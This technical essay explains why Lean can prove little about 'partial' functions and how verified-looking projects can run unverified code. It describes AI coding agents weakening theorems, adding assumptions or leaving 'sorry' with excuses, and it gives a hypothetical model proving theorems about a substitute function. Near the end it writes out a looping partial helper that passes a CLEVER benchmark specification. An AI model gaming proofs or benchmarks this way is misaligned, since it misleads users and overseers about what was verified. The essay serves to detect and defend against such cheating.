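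So for a partial function `f`, one generally can't prove `f x = default`, even when it is true. For example, `footobar` returns `bar1` on every input, and `bar1` is also the default that Lean derives for `Bar`, but `footobar x = bar1` still has no proof. A proof could use only the type of `footobar`, so it would apply equally to a function that always returns `bar2 bar1`, and would show that `bar2 bar1` equals `bar1`, which is false. The exceptions are return types that are enough to prove the equation, such as a type with a single value or one that pairs a number with a proof about it.

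Lean can prove some facts about an opaque constant even though the kernel can't unfold its definition. In *underdefined computable definitions*, a thread started by von Raumer (2025), Miller defined a division function that uses an opaque constant, `divZero`, for any division by zero. The tactic `rfl` can't prove that 2 divided by 0 equals 3 divided by 0, because `divZero 2` and `divZero 3` might differ. Dorais pointed out that `native_decide` can, because it runs the compiled code and accepts the result. The resulting theorem therefore depends on the correctness of both the compiler and the kernel.

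## Which theorems are blocked, and which can still be proved?

`nextPrime` adds 1 before every test, so it can only return a number larger than its input, but nobody can prove this in Lean. Some other statements about `nextPrime` can be proved. The Lean Language Reference says only that the "equational theory" of partial functions is "very weak". The exact rule is that Lean can prove a statement about a partial definition only if it can prove the same statement about every function of that type.

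### The replacement principle

The previous section replaced `nextPrime` with the function that always returns 0, to show that partial definitions can't make Lean inconsistent. We can also replace `nextPrime` with a variable. Suppose f is a partial definition of type A → B, T(f) is a statement about f, and someone has proved T(f).

1. The kernel never unfolds f, so the proof can depend on f only through its type.
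2. A variable g of type A → B has the same type and no body either. Writing g in place of f throughout the proof therefore leaves every step valid, and the result is a proof of T(g).
3. The new proof assumes nothing about g beyond its type, so it proves T(g) for every function g from A to B.

The converse holds because a theorem about every function of type A → B applies to f. So T(f) can be proved exactly when "T(g) for every g" can be proved.

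Some care is necessary in applying this. If T(f) mentions a function that calls f, that function's definition may hide further uses of f, so unfold it first. Two partial definitions need two separate variables, even if they have the same type. The proof also can't use an axiom about f, since that axiom might be false for g. (Lean's three standard axioms don't mention any particular programmer's function.)

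By this principle, if T(g) is false for some function g of the right type, then T(f) has no proof, assuming that Lean is consistent. If T(g) is also true for some other function g of that type, then the negation of T(f) has no proof either. What f does when it runs does not affect the result.

### Testing statements about `nextPrime`

Take the statement that `nextPrime n` exceeds n for every n. The function that always returns 0 has the same type as `nextPrime`, and it fails at once, because 0 does not exceed 0. Lean can check this counterexample:

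```
example : ¬ ∀ (g : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat), n < g n :=
  fun h => Nat.lt_irrefl 0 (h (fun _ => 0) 0)
```

The proof assumes that every function g returns a value greater than its input, applies this assumption to the function that always returns 0, and gets 0 < 0. `nextPrime` doesn't appear in the proof. The conclusion that `n < nextPrime n` has no proof also depends on the replacement principle, which is a fact about Lean's proofs, not a theorem inside Lean.

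The negation has no proof either, because the function that adds 1 to its input does always exceed it. Lean can therefore neither prove nor refute something that is plainly true of the program. The same test works on other statements:

| Statement | True for | False for | What Lean can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n < nextPrime n` for every n | the function that adds 1 | always 0 | Neither prove nor refute it |
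| `nextPrime 7 = 11` | always 11 | always 0 | Neither prove nor refute it |
| `isPrime (nextPrime n)` for every n | always 2 | always 4 | Neither prove nor refute it |
| `nextPrime 0 = 1` | always 1 | always 0 | Neither prove nor refute it |
| `nextPrime (a + b) = nextPrime (b + a)` | every function | no function | Prove it |
| `nextPrime n < nextPrime n` | no function | every function | Refute it |

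The counterexample for `isPrime` has to be 4 instead of 0 because the manual's `isPrime` wrongly accepts both 0 and 1. The statement in the fourth row is true of the program as written, including this bug, but an ordinary proof can't establish it.

The tactic `generalize` makes the replacement inside a proof. For example, `generalize nextPrime = g` turns the goal `n < nextPrime n` into `n < g n`, where `g` could be any function. This step would discard an ordinary function's definition, which the proof often needs, but it discards nothing when the definition is partial. So if the new goal is false for some `g`, trying more tactics will not help.

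The `bv_decide` tactic does something similar automatically. It proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers and treats any definition it doesn't recognize as an unconstrained variable. When it fails, it reports values for the variables that make the statement false. For a goal with a single call to a partial function, these values are often the counterexample needed for the test.

### How the tactics get stuck

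A programmer who hasn't tried the test usually meets the problem as a series of failed tactics. Hamelin (2023), in *Unfold partial function*, had a function that loops on 2 and returns every other number unchanged. An equivalent version is:

```
partial def loopAtTwo (k : Nat) : Nat :=
  if k = 2 then loopAtTwo k else k

example : loopAtTwo 3 = 3 := by
  unfold loopAtTwo   -- fails
```

`delta`, a lower-level tactic for expanding definitions, also failed. `unfold` goes only one level deep, which rules out Hamelin's suspicion that it was unfolding the function repeatedly and might never stop. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference*, `unfold` rewrites a recursive function using a lemma called `f.eq_def`, which states the function's defining equation. `loopAtTwo` has no such lemma. `unfold` also fails on `nextPrime`, which never loops, so the loop on 2 isn't the cause.

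`rfl` has to reduce both sides of `nextPrime 7 = 11` to the same expression, and the left side doesn't reduce. Lean reports that the left-hand side "is not definitionally equal to the right-hand side". This message is easy to misread because Lean also gives it for functions that can be unfolded. In one of the manual's examples, `rfl` fails on `countdown 3 = [3, 2, 1, 0]` for a version of `countdown` that uses well-founded recursion. The newer tactic `cbv` proves this equation by rewriting with the equations Lean generated for `countdown`. Lean generates no equations for `nextPrime`, so `cbv` can't evaluate it. Trying `cbv` after `rfl` fails is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a function is hard or impossible to unfold.

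`simp` simplifies a goal with lemmas from the library, and `simp [f]` also uses the definition of `f` or its equations. `nextPrime` has no definition or equations that `simp` can use, so `simp` may simplify the rest of the goal but leaves the call to `nextPrime` unchanged.

`decide` finds a procedure that can check the statement and evaluates it by reduction until the result is "true" or "false". For `nextPrime 7 = 11`, the procedure compares two numbers, and evaluation stops without a result because `nextPrime 7` doesn't reduce to a number. The variant `decide +kernel` ignores the `irreducible` mark, so it can unfold functions that plain `decide` doesn't, but it can't unfold an opaque constant.

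In *Proofs with opaque Bool functions*, Mac (2021) could not use `rfl`, `simp` or `decide` to prove that the word "zero" contains the letter e, because Lean's string search then relied on a partial helper. `native_decide`, which trusts the compiler, proved this closed statement (one without variables). Since the change Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up*, `native_decide` records each such result as a new axiom, so the replacement principle does not cover the theorem.

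Induction gets a little further before it fails. Applied to `n < nextPrime n`, the tactic `induction n` produces two goals:

```
0 < nextPrime 0
n + 1 < nextPrime (n + 1)      assuming n < nextPrime n
```

The first needs the value of `nextPrime 0`. The second needs a connection between `nextPrime (n + 1)` and `nextPrime n`. The two calls return the same number whenever n + 1 isn't prime, but proving this would require the function's body. The `fun_induction` tactic follows a function's recursive calls, but it supports only structural and well-founded recursion. Induction on the result also fails. `induction nextPrime n` replaces `nextPrime n` with a variable, and the case where that variable is 0 leaves the goal `n < 0`, which is false.

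### A function and its own defining equation

Will Bradley's forum question about general recursion came with an example that looks as if it ought to be easy:

```
partial def silly (k : Nat) : Nat :=
  if k % 2 = 0 then k else silly (k + 1)

def silly' (k : Nat) : Nat :=
  if k % 2 = 0 then k else silly (k + 1)
```

Both functions round a number up to the nearest even number, and their bodies are textually identical. Bradley asked whether a future version of Lean could prove `silly = silly'`.

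The last line of `silly'` calls `silly`, not `silly'`, so `silly'` isn't recursive and Lean accepts it as an ordinary definition that proofs can unfold. After unfolding, `silly = silly'` means that `silly k` equals `if k % 2 = 0 then k else silly (k + 1)` for every k. This is the defining equation of `silly`, which Lean would normally supply as a lemma.

If g always returns 0, then at k = 2 the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is 2, so `silly = silly'` has no proof. It has no refutation either, because a function that rounds up to an even number satisfies the equation.

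It may be impossible to prove two functions equal even when both are partial and have the same code. Suppose a programmer copies `silly` under the name `silly2` and changes the recursive call to match. The kernel then has two opaque constants of type `Nat → Nat`, and the test allows a different replacement for each, such as the constant function 0 for `silly` and the constant function 1 for `silly2`. So `silly = silly2` has no proof.

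Bradley was thinking of library functions. If a library's author marks a terminating function `partial`, users can't prove anything about what it does, and Bradley believed that a string-splitting function in Lean's library had once been marked this way. Marcus Rossel replied that this was "just bad luck". Horațiu Cheval pointed out that k % 2 drops from 1 to 0 at the recursive call in `silly`, so without `partial` and with `termination_by k % 2`, the function passes Lean's termination check. `simp [silly]` then proves that `silly 3 = 4`.

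Could Lean simply accept the defining equation of every partial function? Kyle Miller's `bad`, from the first section, shows why not. Its equation makes a truth value equal to its own negation. With `partial`, Lean accepts the definition and withholds the equation, and one can then prove that the equation is false:

```
partial def bad (b : Bool) : Bool := !bad b

example : bad true ≠ !bad true := by
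  cases bad true <;> decide
```

The proof checks both possible values of `bad true`, and neither equals its own negation. The test gives the same answer, since the statement holds for every function from `Bool` to `Bool`. So the constant `bad` in Lean's logic provably doesn't satisfy the equation the programmer wrote. No run of the program contradicts this theorem, because `bad true` never returns.

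### Statements that hold for every function

The simplest facts that can still be proved are about equal inputs. If a = b, then `nextPrime a = nextPrime b`, as for any function in Lean. The tactic `grind` applies this rule automatically, and `congr 1` uses it in the other direction, reducing a goal like `nextPrime (a + b) = nextPrime (b + a)` to `a + b = b + a`. Without the depth limit of 1, `congr` would also take the sums apart and require a proof that a = b. A programmer can therefore rearrange the code that computes an argument and prove that the change makes no difference, without knowing anything about the partial function that receives it.

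The manual's own example is about two functions that report the next prime to a user. Slightly rewritten, they look like this:

```
def answerUser (k : Nat) : String :=
  s!"The next prime is {nextPrime k}"

def answerOtherUser (k : Nat) : String :=
  let words := ["The", "next", "prime", "is", toString (nextPrime k)]
  " ".intercalate words
```

The first inserts the number into a sentence, and the second joins a list of five strings with spaces. For the input 7, both give "The next prime is 11".

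The theorem `answerUser = answerOtherUser` passes the test because both sides would still produce the same sentence around the same number if any function g replaced `nextPrime`. An older version of The Lean Language Reference proves it with two uses of `simp` and shows the goals in between. Inserting the number into the sentence leaves an extra empty string at the end of the first function's result, and `simp` removes it. The current version proves the theorem with `rfl` alone. Neither proof changes the call to `nextPrime`.

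This theorem would catch a missing space or a misspelled word in one of the functions, but not the bug in `nextPrime`. It is true even though both functions give 1 as the next prime after 0. It would become unprovable if `answerOtherUser` called a copy of `nextPrime` under another name, for the same reason that `silly = silly2` has no proof.

Other statements survive because they are empty:

```
example (n : Nat) : ∃ r, nextPrime n = r := ⟨nextPrime n, rfl⟩
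```

The statement `∃ r, nextPrime n = r` holds for any function, including a partial definition that loops forever, because every function in Lean's logic has a value at every input. It therefore doesn't show that `nextPrime` returns anything when run, and any code satisfies a benchmark specification that only asserts that an output exists. Adding a condition on `r` makes the statement meaningful, but the same proof no longer works. For example, the claim that some `r` satisfies both `nextPrime n = r` and `n < r` is equivalent to `n < nextPrime n`.

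A theorem can also take the missing fact as a hypothesis. For example, if `nextPrime` always exceeds its input, then `nextPrime (nextPrime n)` exceeds n + 1. Lean can prove this implication because it holds for every function. Lean can't prove the hypothesis itself, so anyone who uses the theorem has to justify it by other means.

### Putting the theorem in the return type

The principle covers every function of the same type, so it covers fewer functions when the type is narrower. The function that always returns 0 blocked the proof of `n < nextPrime n`, but a refined return type can exclude that function.

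In Lean, `{r : Nat // k < r}` is the type of pairs consisting of a number r and a proof that k < r. Lean calls such a type a subtype. Here is the search for the next prime with that return type:

```
instance (k : Nat) : Inhabited {r : Nat // k < r} :=
  ⟨⟨k + 1, by omega⟩⟩

partial def primeAbove (k : Nat) : {r : Nat // k < r} :=
  if isPrime (k + 1) then
    ⟨k + 1, by omega⟩
  else
    let ⟨r, h⟩ := primeAbove (k + 1)
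    ⟨r, by omega⟩

theorem primeAbove_gt (k : Nat) : k < (primeAbove k).val :=
  (primeAbove k).property
```

A value of the refined type must come with a proof that it exceeds k, so the existing instance for `Nat` isn't enough. The new instance supplies k + 1, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, proves k < k + 1.

The function now needs a proof wherever it returns. In the first branch, the result is k + 1, and the proof is the same as in the instance. In the second branch, the recursive call returns a number r with a proof h that k + 1 < r. The function can't return this pair unchanged, because its own type requires a proof that k < r, which `omega` derives from h. If a programmer wrote `⟨k, by omega⟩` in the first branch, Lean would reject the definition, because k < k is false.

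The theorem at the end takes one line. `.val` is the number in the pair and `.property` is the proof, so the theorem only restates what the type guarantees. Its proof doesn't unfold `primeAbove`, so by the replacement principle it works for any function g with this return type. The extra information adds little overhead at run time, since a value of a subtype has the same representation in memory as the number alone.

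A return type can even determine the result completely. McCarthy's 91 function returns n - 10 if n is above 100, and otherwise adds 11 to n and applies itself twice. It gives 91 for every n up to 100. A partial version could return a number r with a proof that r equals n - 10 if n is above 100 and 91 otherwise. Every function with this return type gives the same numbers, so one can prove that the result for 50 is 91. Breitner mentions the same technique as a way to define the 91 function by well-founded recursion, where the termination proof needs facts about the function's results while the function is still being defined, and warns that it can be "hard or tedious" for larger examples.

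### When the instance is the hard part

`primeAbove_gt` doesn't show that the result is prime. The function that adds 1 also has the type of `primeAbove`, and it turns 7 into 8. The obvious next step is to add primality to the return type:

`{r : Nat // k < r ∧ isPrime r = true}`

The proofs at each return are still easy, because the function has just tested the number. The instance is harder to provide. It requires a proof that for every `k` there is some `r` above `k` for which `isPrime` returns true, which means proving that there are infinitely many primes and that `isPrime` returns true for them. A `Nonempty` instance is enough, so the proof needn't compute the prime, but a termination proof would need the same fact. Someone who has proved it may as well use it to remove `partial`.

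Wrapping the return type in `Option` avoids the problem:

```
partial def primeAbove? (k : Nat) :
    Option {r : Nat // k < r ∧ isPrime r = true} :=
  if h : isPrime (k + 1) = true then
    some ⟨k + 1, by omega, h⟩
  else
    match primeAbove? (k + 1) with
    | some ⟨r, hr, hp⟩ => some ⟨r, by omega, hp⟩
    | none => none
```

An `Option` type always contains `none`, and Lean already has the instance for it. Naming the test `h` in the `if` makes its result available as a proof, which the first branch returns along with `k + 1`. In the recursive case, `hp` is the proof that `r` passed the test, and it is reused unchanged.

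In exchange, the theorem is weaker. It guarantees only that any number `primeAbove?` returns inside `some` exceeds k and passes `isPrime`. No proof can show that the result isn't `none`, because the function that always returns `none` has the same type. The code returns `none` only if its recursive call does, so it never introduces a `none` itself, but proving this requires access to the body. Code that calls `primeAbove?` therefore has to handle a case that never occurs.

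The refined type also guarantees only the property it states. `primeAbove? 0` returns 1, with a valid proof that `isPrime 1 = true`, because `isPrime` wrongly accepts 1.

### Partial correctness and no more

A refined return type gives us information about the running program even though the kernel has discarded the body. This is because the kernel first checked that the body has the declared type, assuming that the recursive call does.

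`primeAbove 7` rejects 8 and calls `primeAbove 8`, which rejects 9 and calls `primeAbove 9`, which rejects 10 and calls `primeAbove 10`. That last call accepts 11 and returns it with a proof that 10 < 11. The call on 9 turns this into a proof that 9 < 11, the call on 8 gets 8 < 11, and the original call gets 7 < 11. The compiled program doesn't compute these proofs, but Lean has checked the code that would produce them.

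The same reasoning works for any run that returns. Such a run makes finitely many calls, and the innermost ones return without recursion, so their results are right by a proof that Lean has checked. Each outer call builds its proof from the results of the calls inside it. By induction on the number of calls, the function is partially correct, meaning that any result it returns has the property in the return type, provided the compiler has translated the code correctly.

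The argument starts from the innermost call, and there may not be one if the run never returns. `primeAbove_gt` doesn't establish total correctness, even though it holds for every k, because it is about the opaque constant, which has a value at every input whether or not the program returns. A function with the same return type that only calls itself would pass the same checks and satisfy the same theorem. The `Option` version has the same limitation, since a search that never ends doesn't return `none`.

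## How can every proof pass while the code that runs is wrong?

A Lean program can give wrong answers even when every theorem in the project has a complete proof. The theorems may be about a different function from the one the program runs. They may be about a function that calls a partial definition, and hold no matter what that definition returns. Or the partial definition may satisfy its theorem because it never returns. All three can happen in a program that computes greatest common divisors.

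### The theorems are about another function

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of a and b by replacing the pair (a, b) with (b, a % b), where a % b is the remainder on dividing a by b. It stops when the second number is 0 and returns the first. Here are two versions of it, with a program that calls one of them:

```
def gcdModel (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : b = 0 then a else gcdModel b (a % b)
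termination_by b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt a (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)

partial def gcdRun (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if b ≤ 1 then a else gcdRun b (a % b)

def main : IO Unit :=
  IO.println s!"{gcdRun 9 4}"
```

The program prints 4, although 4 doesn't divide 9. The stopping test in `gcdRun` reads `b ≤ 1` where it should read `b = 0`, so it stops one step early:

| Pair | `gcdModel` | `gcdRun` |
|---|---|---|
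| (9, 4) | 4 is not 0, so continue | 4 is above 1, so continue |
| (4, 1) | 1 is not 0, so continue | 1 is not above 1, so return 4 |
| (1, 0) | return 1 | |

When the second number is 1, the function stops and returns the first number instead of the second. Stopping there is a reasonable shortcut, because the greatest common divisor must be 1.

Suppose the file also contains complete proofs of these two theorems:

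```
theorem gcdModel_dvd (a b : Nat) :
    gcdModel a b ∣ a ∧ gcdModel a b ∣ b

theorem dvd_gcdModel (a b d : Nat) :
    d ∣ a → d ∣ b → d ∣ gcdModel a b
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides", so the result divides both inputs, and every common divisor divides the result. Both proofs follow the recursion. If b is 0, the result is a, which divides both a and 0. Otherwise, a number divides both a and b exactly when it divides both b and a % b, so the two pairs have the same greatest common divisor. Since `gcdModel` also terminates, it is totally correct.

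The file has none of the usual warning signs. It contains no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and for these two theorems it shows nothing beyond Lean's standard three. Running it on `main` wouldn't reveal `gcdRun` either, because an opaque constant isn't an axiom.

The file lacks a proof that `gcdRun = gcdModel`. By the replacement principle, Lean can neither prove nor refute this equation, because replacing `gcdRun` with `gcdModel` makes it true and replacing `gcdRun` with the function that always returns 0 makes it false. Correcting the test to `b = 0` would fix the program but would not make the equation provable.

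The tactic `native_decide` can prove that `gcdRun 9 4` differs from `gcdModel 9 4`, but someone has to think of trying those inputs. A better remedy here is to remove `partial`. Whenever `gcdRun` calls itself, b is at least 2 and the remainder is smaller than b, so Lean needs only a short termination proof to accept `gcdRun` as an ordinary function. One can then prove that `gcdRun 9 4 = 4`, which exposes the bug.

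A language model could produce this file without anyone intending to mislead. It marks `gcdRun` as `partial` to get past a termination error. Later it has to prove the function correct, gets stuck, and writes `gcdModel` so it can prove theorems about that instead. The program still calls `gcdRun` because nobody changed that line.

Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, describes related behaviour in Claude Code, the coding agent that wrote the Axon compiler and its proofs. When a proof got difficult, the agent often tried to weaken the theorem's conclusion, add assumptions, or leave part of the proof as `sorry` and explain why that was acceptable. Writing a second, easier function would be a similar compromise, though Rinard doesn't report the agent doing this. It would also be harder to spot than a `sorry`, which Lean warns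 about.

### The theorem holds whatever the partial function returns

Here the theorem is about a function that the program really does run. The function below is meant to reduce a fraction a/b to lowest terms:

```
def lowest (a b : Nat) : Nat × Nat :=
  (a / gcdRun a b, b / gcdRun a b)

theorem lowest_le (a b : Nat) :
    (lowest a b).1 ≤ a ∧ (lowest a b).2 ≤ b := by
  simp [lowest, Nat.div_le_self]
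```

`lowest 9 4` divides both numbers by 4 and returns (2, 1), because division on `Nat` rounds down. The program has turned 9/4 into 2. The theorem is still true, since 2 and 1 are no larger than 9 and 4. Lean can prove it because reducing a fraction never makes either number larger, whatever number `gcdRun` returns.

A user would want to prove that the new fraction equals the old one. Lean can't prove or refute that, because it holds if `gcdRun` always returns 1 and fails if `gcdRun` always returns 2.

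A theorem of this kind can still be valuable if readers know what it covers. In Rinard's Axon compiler, about 5,700 lines are ordinary definitions and 750 are partial ones. The partial ones include the parser, which turns program text into a syntax tree. The compiler's correctness theorems start from that tree, so if the parser read a − b as b − a, Axon would correctly compile the wrong program and no theorem would fail. Rinard lists the parser among the unverified parts and kept it as simple as possible for that reason.

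*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes weak theorems on a large scale. AI agents copied functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, into Lean and proved theorems about the copies. In the first attempt, the agents proved at least one theorem about every function. All the proofs were correct, but a separate review accepted fewer than half of the functions it checked, and only 21% in one file. One weak theorem stated that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could pass each proof too. `lowest_le` would fail this check, because `lowest` is broken and still satisfies it.

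An endless loop can also disappear from a proof. In Boisgérault's thread, Kyle Miller gave an example of a function with a `while` loop that never ends, followed by `return n * 0`. Lean simplified the function to 0 because anything times 0 is 0. So one can prove that the function equals 0, even though a program that runs the loop first would never reach the multiplication.

### The function only calls itself

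A refined return type would have caught the bug in `gcdRun`. If the type required a number equal to `gcdModel a b`, the branch that returns `a` would need a proof that `a` is the right answer whenever b is at most 1. That is false for (4, 1), so Lean would reject the code. But Lean accepts this function, which has such a type:

```
instance (a b : Nat) : Inhabited {g : Nat // g = gcdModel a b} :=
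  ⟨⟨gcdModel a b, rfl⟩⟩

partial def solve (x : Nat × Nat) :
    {g : Nat // g = gcdModel x.1 x.2} :=
  solve x

theorem solve_correct (x : Nat × Nat) :
    (solve x).val = gcdModel x.1 x.2 :=
  (solve x).property
```

Nobody can prove a link to the model for `gcdRun`, which is right on many inputs, but a one-line proof covers every input for `solve`, which computes nothing. The same body works for any refined return type that has a value, however strict the condition, because the function never gets to the point of supplying the proof.

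The `Inhabited` instance had already supplied such a number, so the theorem adds nothing to what was known before anyone wrote `solve`. *SafeVerify*, which checks submitted Lean code, can reject partial definitions because they could allow such infinite loops.

A function that loops forever on only some inputs is easier to miss than `solve`, which never returns an answer. For example, an older form of Euclid's algorithm returns either number if the two are equal, and otherwise subtracts the smaller from the larger and starts again. This works on any pair of positive numbers, but on (5, 0) it subtracts 0 from 5, gets (5, 0) back, and never stops. A partial definition of this algorithm could have the same refined return type as `solve`, with a genuine proof at every step, because subtracting one number from the other doesn't change their common divisors. Every answer it returned would be right,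 but it would hang whenever exactly one input was 0.

The `implemented_by` attribute and foreign code, such as C called through `extern`, create a similar gap. The program runs replacement code that nobody has to prove equal to the original, and Lean's reference manual warns that programs may then diverge from their verified models. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploited such a mismatch in one of Lean's own string functions, whose compiled code and logical definition gave different results, though `#print axioms` did reveal that this "proof" relied on `native_decide`.

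### Are there documented cases?

No paper, news report or forum post seems to document an AI-written Lean project that proves theorems about a model function but runs a separate `partial` function, with no proof linking the two. This is only weak evidence that such projects are rare, because Lean doesn't warn about the mismatch and no published survey seems to have searched public repositories for it. Some people who build tools for AI-written Lean do guard against `partial`. The prompt in *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark, lists it among the ways to cheat, and *Maestro* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, forbids its coding agent to use it.

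The closest thing to a systematic search is *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), which used Claude to audit AI-generated Lean solutions. It found seven implementation issues across five problems. One solution sorted numbers by size when the specification required sorting by number of binary digits. Another kind of error was giving a function too little "fuel", an extra argument that counts down at every call so that the function must stop. Fuel avoids `partial`, but a function that runs out too early can return a wrong answer. These errors are within a single function rather than differences between two functions.

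The best-documented failure of an AI-written Lean project described as verified is a near miss in lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format. Ten agents wrote lean-zip and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any input under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked it with over 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also crashed lean-zip's archive parser with a 156-byte file whose header gave the size of its data as several exabytes. The parser, which reads the data in a `while` loop, tried to allocate that much memory.

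Nobody had proved anything about the parser, so there was no model for it to differ from. Still, a user who had heard only that lean-zip was verified could have been misled, much as a user of `gcdRun` could.

A clearer case of an AI-written model that didn't match the running code comes from outside Lean. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how a benchmark team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The AI models tested on that benchmark wrote specifications that scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real systems.

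AI agents can also supply the link when asked. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that ten Claude agents built a small programming language in a weekend. They wrote an interpreter that uses fuel and a separate set of rules defining what each program should do. They then proved that every successful run of the interpreter follows the rules, and that for every result the rules allow, some amount of fuel lets the interpreter reach it. Axon's certificate checker also has two versions, a logical formula that is convenient in proofs and code that the compiler runs, and the agent proved them equivalent on the third day of the project.

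Another way to avoid the problem is to prove theorems about the same function that runs. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean program for unpacking Zstandard files. Part of it builds a decoding table in an imperative style that is hard to prove things about. Language models proved four properties of the table in about 20 minutes, but they had to change the table-building code to do it. Because they changed that code instead of writing a separate model of it, the theorems apply to the code that runs.

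### Testing the running function against its model

Keeping two versions can be a good decision, because a model should be short and easy to reason about, while production code should be fast, handle errors and work with existing libraries. If a project states that it proved theorems about the model and tested the production code against it, readers can tell what was proved and what was only tested. The gcd file misleadingly suggests that the theorems cover the program.

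The best-known example in Lean is Cedar, Amazon's language for writing rules about who may access what. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lean model of about 1,700 lines and production code in Rust that is roughly ten times as long. The team proved properties of the model, for example that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one that permits it. They then ran both versions on random inputs and compared the answers, for six hours a day on each of several targets. They had considered writing the production code in Lean too and proving it equal to the model, but decided against it because few developers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and engineers would have had to debug the C code it generates.

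Random testing uncovered 21 bugs in Cedar, ten of them by comparing the Rust code with the Lean model. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which side is at fault. In one case, the model rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured string length in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it confused users.

For the gcd example, the comparison takes a few lines, since both functions run in Lean:

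```
def disagreements (n : Nat) : List (Nat × Nat) :=
  (List.range n).flatMap fun a =>
    (List.range n).filterMap fun b =>
      if gcdRun a b = gcdModel a b then none else some (a, b)
```

With n = 10, this tries all 100 pairs of numbers from 0 to 9 and lists the 55 on which the functions disagree. In general, `gcdRun` is wrong whenever the two numbers have no common divisor above 1, except on (1, 0) and (1, 1). About 61% of random pairs of large numbers have no such divisor, so ten random tests would almost certainly expose the bug.

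Ten tests chosen by hand might not expose the error. Someone testing a greatest common divisor is likely to pick pairs with an interesting answer, such as (12, 8), (48, 36) or (100, 75), and `gcdRun` gets all of these right. *Formal*, a tool that compares code with a Lean model, reports in its own example that a function "matches" after trying the five inputs listed in the file. `gcdRun` would also match its model on all five inputs if the file listed the three pairs above plus (7, 7) and (10, 0).

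More tests don't necessarily help if they are all alike. Disselkoen and colleagues found that even when their tests ran every line of the relevant code, over a third of the conditions in the generated rules were simply "true" or "false" and so tested very little. They wrote a new generator that brought that share below 10%. Some bugs still got through. For example, the generator never produced an input that triggered a mistake in how the Rust code implemented one of Cedar's basic operations.

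Comparison testing also can't find a mistake that both versions share. The theorems help here, because nobody could have proved `gcdModel_dvd` if `gcdModel` had the same faulty test as `gcdRun`. But they help only with properties that somebody thought to state, and only under assumptions that are true of the real program. Andrews and Zhang tested each of their Lean copies against real Python on at least 50,000 inputs before proving anything about it, and some theorems with valid proofs were still false of Python. Their copy of a JSON encoder, for example, assumed that the computer never runs out of memory. To catch such errors, they also run every accepted statement against real Python. Tolmach and Klaus recommend comparing a model with the original program on generated inputs as a low-effort way to catch some of the model's errors, but add that this doesn't prove the two equivalent.

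Testing is especially weak at checking termination. A run that hasn't finished after an hour might finish a minute later, and runs that finish don't guarantee that runs on other inputs will. Cedar's daily tests missed a bug that made the validator, which checks rules for type errors, run forever on certain inputs, because those inputs were too unlikely to come up. The team found the bug while writing the termination proof that Lean required for the model. Lean would not have required the proof if they had marked that function `partial`.

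## How do AI coding benchmarks and checking tools handle partial definitions?

Benchmarks for AI-written verified code usually give the model a Lean file that fixes a function's name and type and states a theorem about it. The model fills in the function's body and the proof. This prevents the problem in the gcd example, where the theorems were about one function and the program ran another.

In this setup, a model also gains little by marking the required function `partial`. The replacement principle then applies, so the theorem has a proof only if it holds for every function of that type. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapted 161 Python exercises into Lean tasks of this kind. Each CLEVER specification is a predicate that takes the implementation as an argument, so a proof about a partial implementation would also work for any other function of the same type.

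Even a weak specification usually rules out a partial definition. Thakur and colleagues criticize an older benchmark, FVAPPS, for a problem about buying votes in which a program that always returns 0 satisfies all four theorems. A partial definition would satisfy only the theorem that the answer is at least 0, so returning 0 is the better way to cheat on that problem.

### CLEVER's "there exists a result"

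CLEVER's specifications end with a clause of this form:

```
∃ result, implementation n = result ∧ spec result
```

In some of the paper's examples, a comment labels this clause "program termination". It reads as if it required the program to return something. But the part that says a result exists is true of every function, as it was for `nextPrime`, so the whole clause is equivalent to saying that the implementation's value meets the specification:

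```
example (f : Nat → Nat) (S : Nat → Prop) (n : Nat) :
    (∃ r, f n = r ∧ S r) ↔ S (f n) :=
  ⟨fun ⟨_, rfl, s⟩ => s, fun s => ⟨f n, rfl, s⟩⟩
```

The redundancy is harmless for most implementations, because Lean checks termination before anyone proves the clause. But if the implementation is partial or calls a partial function, the clause can be true of a program that never returns.

A prompt template in *BRIDGE* (2025) shows the same problem more clearly. It asks a model for a theorem about termination, but the theorem states only that some output equals the function's value. The template also asks for a proof that a "recursion relation" is well-founded, which sounds more like a termination argument, but that statement doesn't mention the function, so a model could prove it about a relation unrelated to the function's recursive calls.

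*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) handles termination differently. It has models write imperative code in a framework built on Lean. In the paper's example, the `while` loop comes with a quantity that must decrease, such as n - i for a loop that counts i up to n. This checks that the loop itself terminates, but programs in the framework can call any pure Lean function, and the decreasing quantity does not show whether those calls return.

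### Hiding the partial definition in a helper

CLEVER fixes the type of `implementation`, so a model can't give it a refined return type. It can give one to a helper function, though. Here is how that would look for CLEVER's problem 53, which asks for the sum of two integers:

```
instance (x y : Int) : Inhabited {r : Int // r - x - y = 0} :=
  ⟨⟨x + y, by omega⟩⟩

partial def helper (x y : Int) : {r : Int // r - x - y = 0} :=
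  helper x y

def implementation (x y : Int) : Int := (helper x y).val

theorem correctness (x y : Int) :
    ∃ r, implementation x y = r ∧ r - x - y = 0 :=
  ⟨implementation x y, rfl, (helper x y).property⟩
```

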